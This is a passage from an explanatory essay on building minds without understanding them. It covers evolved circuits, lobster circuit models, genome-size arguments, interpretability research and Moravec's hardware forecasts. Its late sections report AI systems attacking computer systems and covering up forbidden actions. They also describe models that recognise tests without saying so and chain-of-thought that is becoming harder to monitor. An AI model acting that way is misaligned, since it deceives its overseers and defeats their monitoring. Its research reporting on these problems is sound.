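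Thompson started with fifty random configurations. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the resulting circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. It copied the best configuration unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by combining and slightly mutating configurations that had scored well. None of the first fifty circuits could do the task. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the program continue and analysed the best circuit of generation 5,000.

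To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and kept each change only if the circuit still worked. This left 32 cells that he could not hold constant without harming the circuit. Some of them had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these constant severely damaged the circuit, even though no other cell used that cell's result. He suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic effects.

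A human designer would have ruled out such influences. Thompson explains that designing a circuit in full physical detail would mean solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Engineers avoid this by dividing the circuit into parts they can understand separately and restricting how those parts affect one another. A genetic algorithm doesn't need to do this, because it tests the whole circuit and compares scores. A mutation that makes one cell do two jobs, or that uses a stray electrical effect, survives as long as the score is good enough. Selection for performance alone therefore favors separable parts only when they improve performance.

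The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded the best settings into another area of the same chip, the score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. A simulation based only on the chip's wiring diagram would miss the interactions between unconnected cells, much as the worm's connectome leaves out neuropeptides.

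### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Even when a circuit has few parts and a well-known task, its behaviour may reveal little about its settings. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this in a small group of neurons that drives part of a lobster's stomach. Three types of neuron fire in bursts, one after another, and the cycle repeats about every one and a half seconds. In their simplified model, one neuron stood for each type, and seven synapses connected them. They had five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, and the other three any of six. They simulated every combination:

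- 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of neurons
- 5^4 × 6^3 = 135,000 combinations of synaptic strengths
- 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits

The neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of the simulated circuits, or 20%. Prinz and her colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. Of the simulated circuits, 452,516, or 2.2% of the total, fell within the normal range on every feature. These successful circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of their seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the strongest value tested. The seventh was nearly always weak, as it is in real lobsters.

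Knowing the normal rhythm would therefore let a researcher rule out all but one in 45 of the model's circuits, leaving more than 450,000. More precise measurements wouldn't identify the right one. Prinz and colleagues picked three of the successful circuits and looked for others within 10% of them on all 15 features. Each had between 207 and 633 matches, and most synapses still varied over their full range. BAAIWorm's settings are uncertain for the same reason. As Prinz and colleagues suggest, observing how the rhythm responds to chemicals that alter neurons would probably exclude more circuits, but that requires an experiment, not just a longer recording.

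Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned whether real circuits are built with such different properties. A model can show which settings would work, but not which ones lobsters have. Prinz and her colleagues did have some evidence from animals, since earlier measurements of the same identified neuron had found that currents passed through its membrane several times more easily in some individuals than in others. Even if all lobsters turn out to be alike, it is still hard to work backwards from the rhythm to the settings.

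Researchers can still find general rules for such circuits. *Rhythmic circuit function*, a later study, used 100 different sets of values that produced similar rhythms in a modified version of the model. The rhythm was more robust to changes in the synapses than to changes in the neurons' own electrical properties. The large number of solutions helps someone who wants to build such a circuit, because any of them will do. But Prinz and colleagues had started with the lobster's wiring pattern and with neurons chosen for lifelike behaviour, so an engineer who knew neither would succeed much less often than one time in 45.

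### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that AI would arrive slowly because brains are hard to understand. They were answering the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines more intelligent than people to bring about a singularity by 2045. Allen and Greaves described a "complexity brake", in which progress slows as scientists learn more about a natural system, because they need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it. The economist Arnold Kling, who quotes their main passage in *The Complexity Brake*, thought the same was true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers replied that the world had been hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it.

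AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides the argument into three routes to human-level AI, which are understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it, and creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. He thought duplication would require a good understanding of how the brain's parts behave, and he expected the complexity brake to slow AI research as well. AI Impacts judged that he had not given enough support for these claims. Nobody can tell whether brain science will succeed by a given date without some measure of how fast it is moving and how far it has to go. The experiments on the chip and the lobster circuit show that analysis can fail even when data are plentiful, but they don't provide such a measure or show how long it would take to find a better method.

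Allen and Greaves also contrasted the regular arrays of a computer's memory with the brain, where they said evolution and environment had refined every circuit individually. If that were literally true, neuroscientists would have to explain the circuits one at a time. The conditions under which evolution works and the size of the genome both give reason to hope for something simpler.

### When evolution produces modules

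Thompson's circuit was not penalized for extra connections, and its task never changed. Under other conditions, evolution can produce modules, which are groups of parts with many connections inside the group and few to the rest. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that changing goals could have this effect if the goals share the same sub-problems. Suppose a circuit must sometimes report whether two pairs of inputs both contain a mismatch, and at other times whether either pair does. If it has a separate mismatch detector for each pair, it can adapt by changing only the step that combines their results, whereas without separate detectors it may have to evolve again from scratch. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) worked out mathematically how changing goals could produce modules in a simple model, and why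 such changes can make evolution much faster than it is under a constant goal.

Modules can also arise from pressure to limit connections. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, simulated the evolution of networks under pressure both to perform well and to limit their connections. These networks became significantly more modular than ones selected only for performance, and they adapted faster to new environments. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that the same pressure led to modules arranged in a hierarchy. Without it, no hierarchy evolved, even when the task was hierarchical. Nerve fibres take up space and energy, so brains probably evolved under a similar pressure.

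The effect does not always appear. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that modules rarely evolved when mutations were simulated by adding a random number to the strength of an interaction, a common method. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, a study of simulated hosts and parasites, modularity did not increase under any setting tried, even when only half of the relevant features kept changing.

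Modules would make a brain easier to explain, but an investigator would still have to find the boundaries between them and then work out what each one does. The 6502 microprocessor has clear modules in a clear hierarchy, but Jonas and Kording couldn't recover them with the methods they tried.

### How much design fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome takes 750 megabytes. The wiring and connection strengths of a human brain would take about 600 terabytes to record, roughly 800,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't contain a list of the brain's synapses, although a roundworm's genome, with 100 million base pairs, has ample room to list the worm's 5,000 synapses.

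The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argued that most animal behaviour is innate. Animals are born with highly structured wiring that lets them learn quickly, and the genome must hold compressed rules for producing this wiring. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* applies the idea to artificial networks, with learning as an inner loop and evolution as an outer loop. Its results suggest that encoding a network's wiring in a small genome favours simple, reusable circuit patterns. A neuroscientist might then have to explain each pattern only once.

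Kurzweil had already drawn a bolder conclusion from the size of the genome, which the biologist P. Z. Myers disputed in August 2010. According to a press report, Kurzweil reasoned that the genome could be compressed to about 50 million bytes, that half of this described the brain, and that the brain's design was therefore equivalent to about a million lines of code. He also predicted, according to the report, that people would reverse-engineer the brain within ten years. In a blog post that Gizmodo reprinted as *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers called the premise that the genome contains the brain's design "utterly false". In his view, the genome supplies molecular tools and some rules for when to use them, and the brain develops from the interactions of billions of cells with each other and their surroundings. One small protein, RHEB, would take up about twelve bytes of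 Kurzweil's program, but biologists had to discover by experiment how it works with other proteins because they could not have calculated this from the sequence.

Kurzweil answered that he had said two decades, not one. He said he had used the genome only to argue that the brain's design was less complex than people feared, and had never proposed to work out the brain from it. He added that the brain's structure is repetitive, with the cerebellum containing about ten billion copies of a module with four types of neuron. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) pointed out that the two men agreed that reverse-engineering the brain requires examining the brain. They still disagreed about whether the size of the genome limits the brain's complexity.

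Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, argued that a small amount of initial information can start a process that gathers much more. Similarly, we can't infer from the number of transistors in an Intel processor that operating systems and computer games are simple. He wrote that the cortex repeats similar elements, but that each of its main neurons is unique and the genome doesn't specify the differences between them.

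Myers is right about the adult brain, but Kurzweil never denied this. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that the brain's wiring contains a million times as much information as the genome. He thought the wiring begins with a good deal of randomness and then organises itself as a person encounters the world. If so, most of the extra information is random or learned, and an engineer would not have to design it, because a machine could also draw random numbers and learn from experience. The comparison with Intel is therefore less damaging than it looks, since programmers have to write a processor's software but a child forms memories through experience.

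A brain's design may be as short as Kurzweil and Byrnes suppose and still be hard to discover, or to understand once someone has found it. Thompson's circuit had a genome of only 1,800 bits, or 225 bytes. He could read every bit, run the circuit as often as he liked and hold any cell constant, but he could only suggest how its unconnected cells affected the rest. The same settings also produced different results on another patch of silicon, just as a genome does nothing without a cell to read it.

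Knowing the rules of growth and learning would probably be enough to build a mind, even if nobody could explain the resulting wiring. Zador argues that evolution has prepared the newborn brain to learn particular things, which suggests that the learning rule is the smaller part of the problem. A system built with only the learning rule might need much more training to make up for the missing preparation.

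### Building without understanding

Allen's argument is strongest against people who plan to understand the brain before building AI. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* compares them to inventors who wanted to fly. Engineers built aircraft even though an anatomical drawing might be too coarse to explain how a bird stays up. They did, however, come to understand their own machines.

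Thompson's circuit worked before he had analysed it, and he was busy with another project while it evolved. Progress can also come from trained networks that nobody fully understands. Myers had listed protein folding among the problems people would have to solve before they could simulate a brain from its genome. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a trained network, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could, but it did not give biologists a simple theory of how proteins fold. Myers's prediction was still correct, because he had said only that no computer would be able to work out everything an unknown protein does from its sequence by 2020.

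Searching for a design instead of understanding it, however, takes many trials. Thompson's program tested fifty circuits in each of 5,000 generations, a total of 250,000 trials. Each trial took five seconds, so the experiment took between two and three weeks. A lack of understanding therefore doesn't have to make progress slow, but it can make progress depend on hardware, because testing a candidate mind would take far longer than five seconds.

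## Trained networks: built without being understood

Engineers can read every weight in a trained network (the strength of a connection between two units), record the activity of every unit and repeat any run, none of which neuroscientists can do with a brain. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they can also measure and repeat the training that produced the network. If people still don't understand such a network, missing data can't be the reason. Many of these networks also do useful work, so they are the best available test of whether people have to understand a mind before they can build one.

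### Training in place of design

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by it. An engineer wants it to turn 2 into 6, and w starts at 1, so the output is 2. The training program measures the squared error and moves w slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new w = old w − rate × 2 × (output − target) × input

With a rate of 0.05, w rises from 1 to 1.8, then to 2.28, and settles at 3, which nobody typed in. Anyone could have worked out that value, but the same procedure can adjust billions of weights together when no one knows what they should be.

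The engineer supplies only an architecture (how the units connect), an objective (the error to reduce), a learning rule and some data. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, though the trained network has millions of weights. Timothy Lillicrap worked at DeepMind, and Konrad Kording had co-written the microprocessor study.

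Alan Turing proposed something similar in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He guessed that a machine would need about 10^9 bits of storage to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need fifty years to fill that storage, even if they discarded nothing. Turing suggested writing a "child machine" instead and educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. He expected to try one child machine after another, much as evolution does, but faster because the experimenter could judge which changes were promising.

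Turing also expected that the machine's teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside it. He thought adequate hardware would arrive and the problem was "mainly one of programming", an early form of the view McCarthy and lsusr later defended. But he underestimated how much information the machine would have to store. At his own programming rate, one person would need nearly eight million years to write GPT-3's 350 gigabytes.

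### The recipe and the finished network

For Lillicrap and Kording, understanding a system requires a description compact enough for people to communicate and use. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any small set leaves out much that would improve a player's game. In 2019, researchers also could not readily shrink networks that classify photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and a person could not read even those smaller networks.

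Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the world, which contains many facts that can't be derived from general principles. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, often belong to children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. People know something about each of roughly 30,000 kinds of object. A description that left out all such facts might be short, but a system built from it would not perform as well.

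This leaves the training recipe as the compact description. With it, someone can build another network that does the same job, which is what design knowledge was supposed to make possible, but the recipe doesn't explain how the finished network works. Lillicrap and Kording consider it more useful than the weights, because an engineer can change the recipe to build something new, while the weights are good for little except the task the network already performs. For them, a real explanation of the finished network would be a language in which engineers could write a powerful network directly, without training it, and nobody had one in 2019.

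Their argument works better for the facts a network stores than for the procedures it uses. A telephone directory doesn't compress well either, yet anyone can learn to look up a number in it. A network may likewise have fairly simple procedures for retrieving facts, adding numbers or finding a rhyme, even if the facts fill gigabytes.

Training sometimes produces simpler solutions. In grokking, a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly starts to handle new ones correctly. Measures of its internal complexity usually fall at about the same time. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

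### From networks to brains

Lillicrap and Kording see no reason their argument wouldn't also apply to brains, which learn about a complicated world by changing their connections. Explaining an adult's synapses may be prohibitively hard, but whatever is in place before learning begins has to fit in the genome. They advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. If they are right, lsusr's "handful of papers" could describe how to build a mind without explaining any of an adult's thoughts.

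Many neuroscientists hope for a summary of the brain's activity that is both short and accurate. Physicists have one for a gas, whose behaviour they can predict from its temperature and pressure without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording answer that a gas is a special case. Its atoms are interchangeable and past events affect them only briefly, while every cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of events going back to birth.

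The comparison between brains and artificial networks is imperfect because people wrote the recipe for the networks and therefore know it, whereas nobody wrote the brain's, and the experts Carlsmith consulted did not agree on how brains learn. Evolution found the genome by trial and error, so the genome may resemble a set of trained weights more than a hundred tidy lines of code. Thompson could not fully explain even his small evolved circuit. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is therefore a good reason to look for the brain's learning rules, but it does not show that they will be easy to find or understand.

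Lillicrap and Kording also had doubts, because real brains may be more modular, noisier or closer to linear than artificial networks, and any of these differences could make brains easier to understand. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already considered artificial networks whose wiring, learning rule and entire training were known. According to the paper, an explanation of such networks probably would not carry over directly to the brain, but neuroscientists might design better experiments once they had decided what would count as understanding.

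### Tracing one answer

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces new tokens one at a time. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between token positions, and artificial neurons then process the information at each position. Researchers who tried to explain models neuron by neuron found that many neurons responded to apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

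Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a way around this problem, developed at Anthropic. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from one prompt to one output:

1. The researchers train a second network to reproduce what the model's neurons do, using units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them correspond to something a person can name.
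2. They run the model on a prompt. Since the features do not reproduce the neurons exactly, they add an error term for each gap. They copy the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying the first feature's activity by the strength of the link between them. The sum of these contributions determines how active the later feature becomes.
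4. They remove the features that matter least, because even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Removing about nine tenths of the graph's nodes costs 20% of the behaviour it explains.
5. They read samples of text that activate each remaining feature, give it a label, and group similar features by hand.
6. They suppress or replace some of the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

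Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using 30 million features. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly produced "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model produced "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step was real.

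Ameisen and colleagues traced how the same model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the approximate size of the sum while another finds the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and the two together give 95. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. No engineer at Anthropic chose this method, which differs from how schools teach addition.

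Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Whether a graph is satisfying is also a matter of judgement. Ameisen and colleagues used a more objective measure on an 18-layer test model. They replaced its neurons with features, without error terms to correct them, and checked how often the result gave the same next token as the original. It did so on half of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones.

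Several groups have since replicated and extended the work, including researchers at Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Goodfire. In a review of the results, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath write that understanding a model is more like biology than engineering, because its mechanisms emerge without anyone programming them.

### Whether single neurons make sense

Attribution graphs use features because neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable. Cammarata had helped find the early examples that persuaded the field that most were not. The best known was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report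 in *MIT Technology Review*.

The last layer of that image model had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, so positive and negative activity count separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that only about 1.7% of a model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

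Some of the remaining confusion comes from how neurons develop. During training, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include.

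Other work supports parts of this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description of a model in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one that uses learned features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron is active for two unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributes the name "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

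In Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also tested how many neurons matter at any moment. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in a Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of the neurons, another model judged with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, although the comparison with random text made this a fairly easy test. The researchers concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

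In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models and found a less encouraging trend. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%, but the number they need keeps growing. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it rises from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, which is far too many for an investigator to follow, even one who understood each neuron perfectly.

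Other critics were harsher. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of top models' inner workings that researchers understand below 0.01%. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can probably both be roughly right, because Cammarata is counting parts that someone can label, while Hilton seems to mean how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. Every transistor in the 6502 chip was simple, yet Jonas and Kording couldn't work out from the chip's activity how it ran a game. But neurons with clear meanings would give investigators a much better start than transistors did, because they could learn something about the model's task from a label such as "John".

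### From explaining models to monitoring them

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms. Over the course of 2026, it shifted its focus to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a full account had proved difficult and the team needed to investigate misbehaviour in current models (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

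Lindsey and Cammarata disagree about how promising the detailed approach is, but they are less opposed than the timing suggests. A team that needs results within 18 months may give up on full explanation even if it is possible, and Cammarata does not say that anyone has achieved it for a large language model. The neuron results are only weeks old, so it is too early to say whether Anthropic's team turned away from the detailed approach just as it became easier.

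One of the newer methods translates a model's internal activity into English, without trying to identify the mechanisms behind it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of activity values into a written description, and the second tries to recover the values from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have carried much of the information. The best versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the values.

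The method has already helped researchers find a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. But the descriptions can include details that are plainly false, such as a king whom the text never mentions. The translator is itself a trained network that nobody fully understands, so its users need other evidence before they believe its descriptions.

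### What opacity has cost AI developers

In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording included GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs, among the models that nobody understood well. By 2026, AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, according to Lindsey, who gives such incidents as reasons for the team's change of direction. Engineers made this progress in seven years while understanding only a tiny part of what they had built. Their lack of understanding has clearly not been a general brake on what AI can do, although Allen expected his complexity brake to slow AI as well as neuroscience. Progress might have been even faster if people had understood the networks, but nobody can test this.

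Progress probably depends more on trial and error because engineers don't understand how trained networks work. In 2019 engineers looked inside their networks mainly to see whether training had stalled, and Lillicrap and Kording found that attempts to explain the finished networks gave little help in improving them. An engineer who can't calculate the effect of a change to a network's design or training has to train a network and measure it. Ten choices with three options each give 59,049 possible combinations. Engineers narrow these down with experience and with tests on small networks, but a short test can mislead them. For example, grokking was discovered because a researcher forgot to stop a training run, and the network would have looked like a failure if the run had been stopped as intended.

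This is evidence that trial and error plays a large part, but it doesn't measure how much computing trial and error uses. Lack of understanding also isn't the reason for every experiment, since aircraft engineers understand their designs well and still use wind tunnels.

Running the finished network may also take more computation than necessary. A language model with ten billion weights does about twenty billion operations for each token, so it uses billions of operations to add 36 and 59, which a processor can do in one instruction. The comparison is a little unfair because the same network can also write poems, but it suggests how much less hardware a designer with a better understanding might need. Byrnes needs reductions on this scale to fit a mind onto a gaming PC. Interpretability research hasn't yet produced them. So far it has mainly explained parts of large networks, not replaced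 those networks with small programs.

### What opacity means for safety

There is much stronger evidence that opacity limits how sure we can be of a model's behavior. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs because tracing a mechanism once shows that the model has it. To show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, an investigator would have to account for the three quarters of prompts that the graphs didn't satisfactorily explain, as well as all the prompts nobody has tried.

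Testing a model's behaviour has a similar gap, which gets worse if the model can recognise a test. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without writing this down. They couldn't confirm this directly, but the signs appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic.

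A model that fails to answer dangerous questions may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the information rather than remove it. Studying neurons helped to show how, which is a point in favour of the approach. But when neurons were used to detect harmful text, they usually did worse than classifiers trained for the job.

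Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. An alarm gives investigators something to check, as the Russian replies did, but without one they can't yet tell whether the model is safe or the monitor has missed something.

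## Forecasts based on brain-equivalent hardware

If engineers find capable AI systems mainly through trial and error, which uses computing power, the arrival of those systems may depend on the price of hardware. Several forecasters have assumed such a link. They estimated how much computing a brain does, worked out when people could afford that much, and expected human-level AI then or some years later. Some of their dates have now arrived, so at least part of the reasoning can be checked.

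### Moravec's forecasts

Hans Moravec was a student of John McCarthy, who thought existing computers were fast enough and joked that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec worked on computer vision in the early 1970s and found his laboratory's main computer far too slow even for that. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his estimates changed over the years:

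| Time of forecast | Brain's operations per second | Machine that would match it | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, built with an effort like the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

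Moravec's early dates depended on funding that never came. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* said that computers were a million times too weak and that the gap could close in ten years. He later revised his estimate of the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. This raised the requirement tenfold, but computing had become cheaper faster than he expected, so his predicted date hardly changed.

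The best-known forecast of this kind is in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He argued that AI made little progress between 1960 and 1990 because the machines its researchers used got no faster. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI laboratories used the gains to buy cheaper machines for more people, so a typical program still ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across country.

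Moravec estimated how much computing speed different abilities require. A robot could follow a white line with 1 MIPS and a road with 100, and he expected it to need 10,000 to find objects in clutter. Chess seemed to support him. Computer companies had lent chess programmers their best machines while the computing power available to other AI programs barely grew, and chess programs had kept improving. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought Kasparov might plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and Moravec could have explained a tenth or a hundredth just as easily.

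### Whose computer sets the pace?

Robin Hanson asked whether progress was supposed to follow the typical researcher's computer or the best one any researcher had. If it followed the best one, a government could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied that moving the machines from 99% of laboratories to the remaining 1% would give those laboratories a hundred times as much computing power, a lead of about seven years, but that the political row would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the remaining laboratories would still each have ten times as much computing power as before.

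Moravec then worked out a simple model. A researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million, and the price of computing halves every year. With a fixed budget of $200 million, the date depends on how many researchers share it:

| Researchers | Year in which each has enough computing |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 500 | 19 |
| 125 | 17 |
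| 10 | 14 |

Moravec didn't believe the last row of the table. He wrote that ten people could not do enough trial and error in fourteen years, because many discoveries depend on luck and so require many attempts. Hanson replied that if the number of workers made no difference to efficiency, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. That plan is absurd because researchers build on earlier results, which Moravec's model did not account for. Moravec conceded that if computing power suddenly became abundant, other bottlenecks would appear.

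Moravec also wondered whether "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase the computing available to its researchers. Microsoft later built supercomputers for OpenAI, and a few companies now concentrate computing much as Hanson had suggested. Progress has been fast, as Moravec's argument implies, but these companies also hired thousands of researchers, so their success doesn't show whether computing or researchers mattered more.

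### What a home computer can do now

In 1998, Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 10^14 operations per second before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999 (about $1,000 in 1998 dollars), performs about that many floating-point operations per second. Moravec counted instructions, which are not quite the same as floating-point operations, but his forecast was still very accurate for one made so far ahead.

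Moravec was much less accurate about memory. He thought computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and that the brain had the same ratio, with a byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. A machine that matched the brain would therefore have 100 terabytes, about three thousand times as much as the RTX 5090. His ratio of memory to speed no longer holds for the chips that do most of AI's arithmetic.

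According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and that a $1,000 computer would provide this in 2023. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of ten billion brains by 2049, and the same power to cost one cent by 2059. In 2023 the best gaming graphics card, the RTX 4090, cost $1,599 and did about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Even adjusted for inflation, his forecast of computing power per dollar was more than 200 times too high. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the computer he described will arrive about twenty years late.

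Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil claimed that a machine would become intelligent as soon as it was fast enough. Moravec compared progress to a flood that had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the highest peaks, including hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century, or by about 2048. Kurzweil bet in 2002 that a computer would pass for a person in a typed conversation by 2029.

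When affordable hardware reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, a gaming card could run a modest language model that wrote fluent text and useful programs. It could not run anything with the full abilities of a person, and the most capable systems needed data centres. Moravec was also partly wrong about the order in which machines would acquire human abilities. They became good at conversation, which he had expected to be among the last, while robots were still clumsy with their hands.

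### Running a model and training one

Language models now take roughly as much computing to run as the lower brain estimates. For every token, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with each parameter it uses. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, nearly all of them weights.) At 50 tokens a second, this gives:

- 10^11 parameters × 2 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s
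- 10^12 parameters × 2 × 50 = 10^14 FLOP/s

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those active parameters count here. Carlsmith's range for the computation needed to process spikes arriving at synapses also begins at 10^13 FLOP/s, and his preferred estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 FLOP/s.

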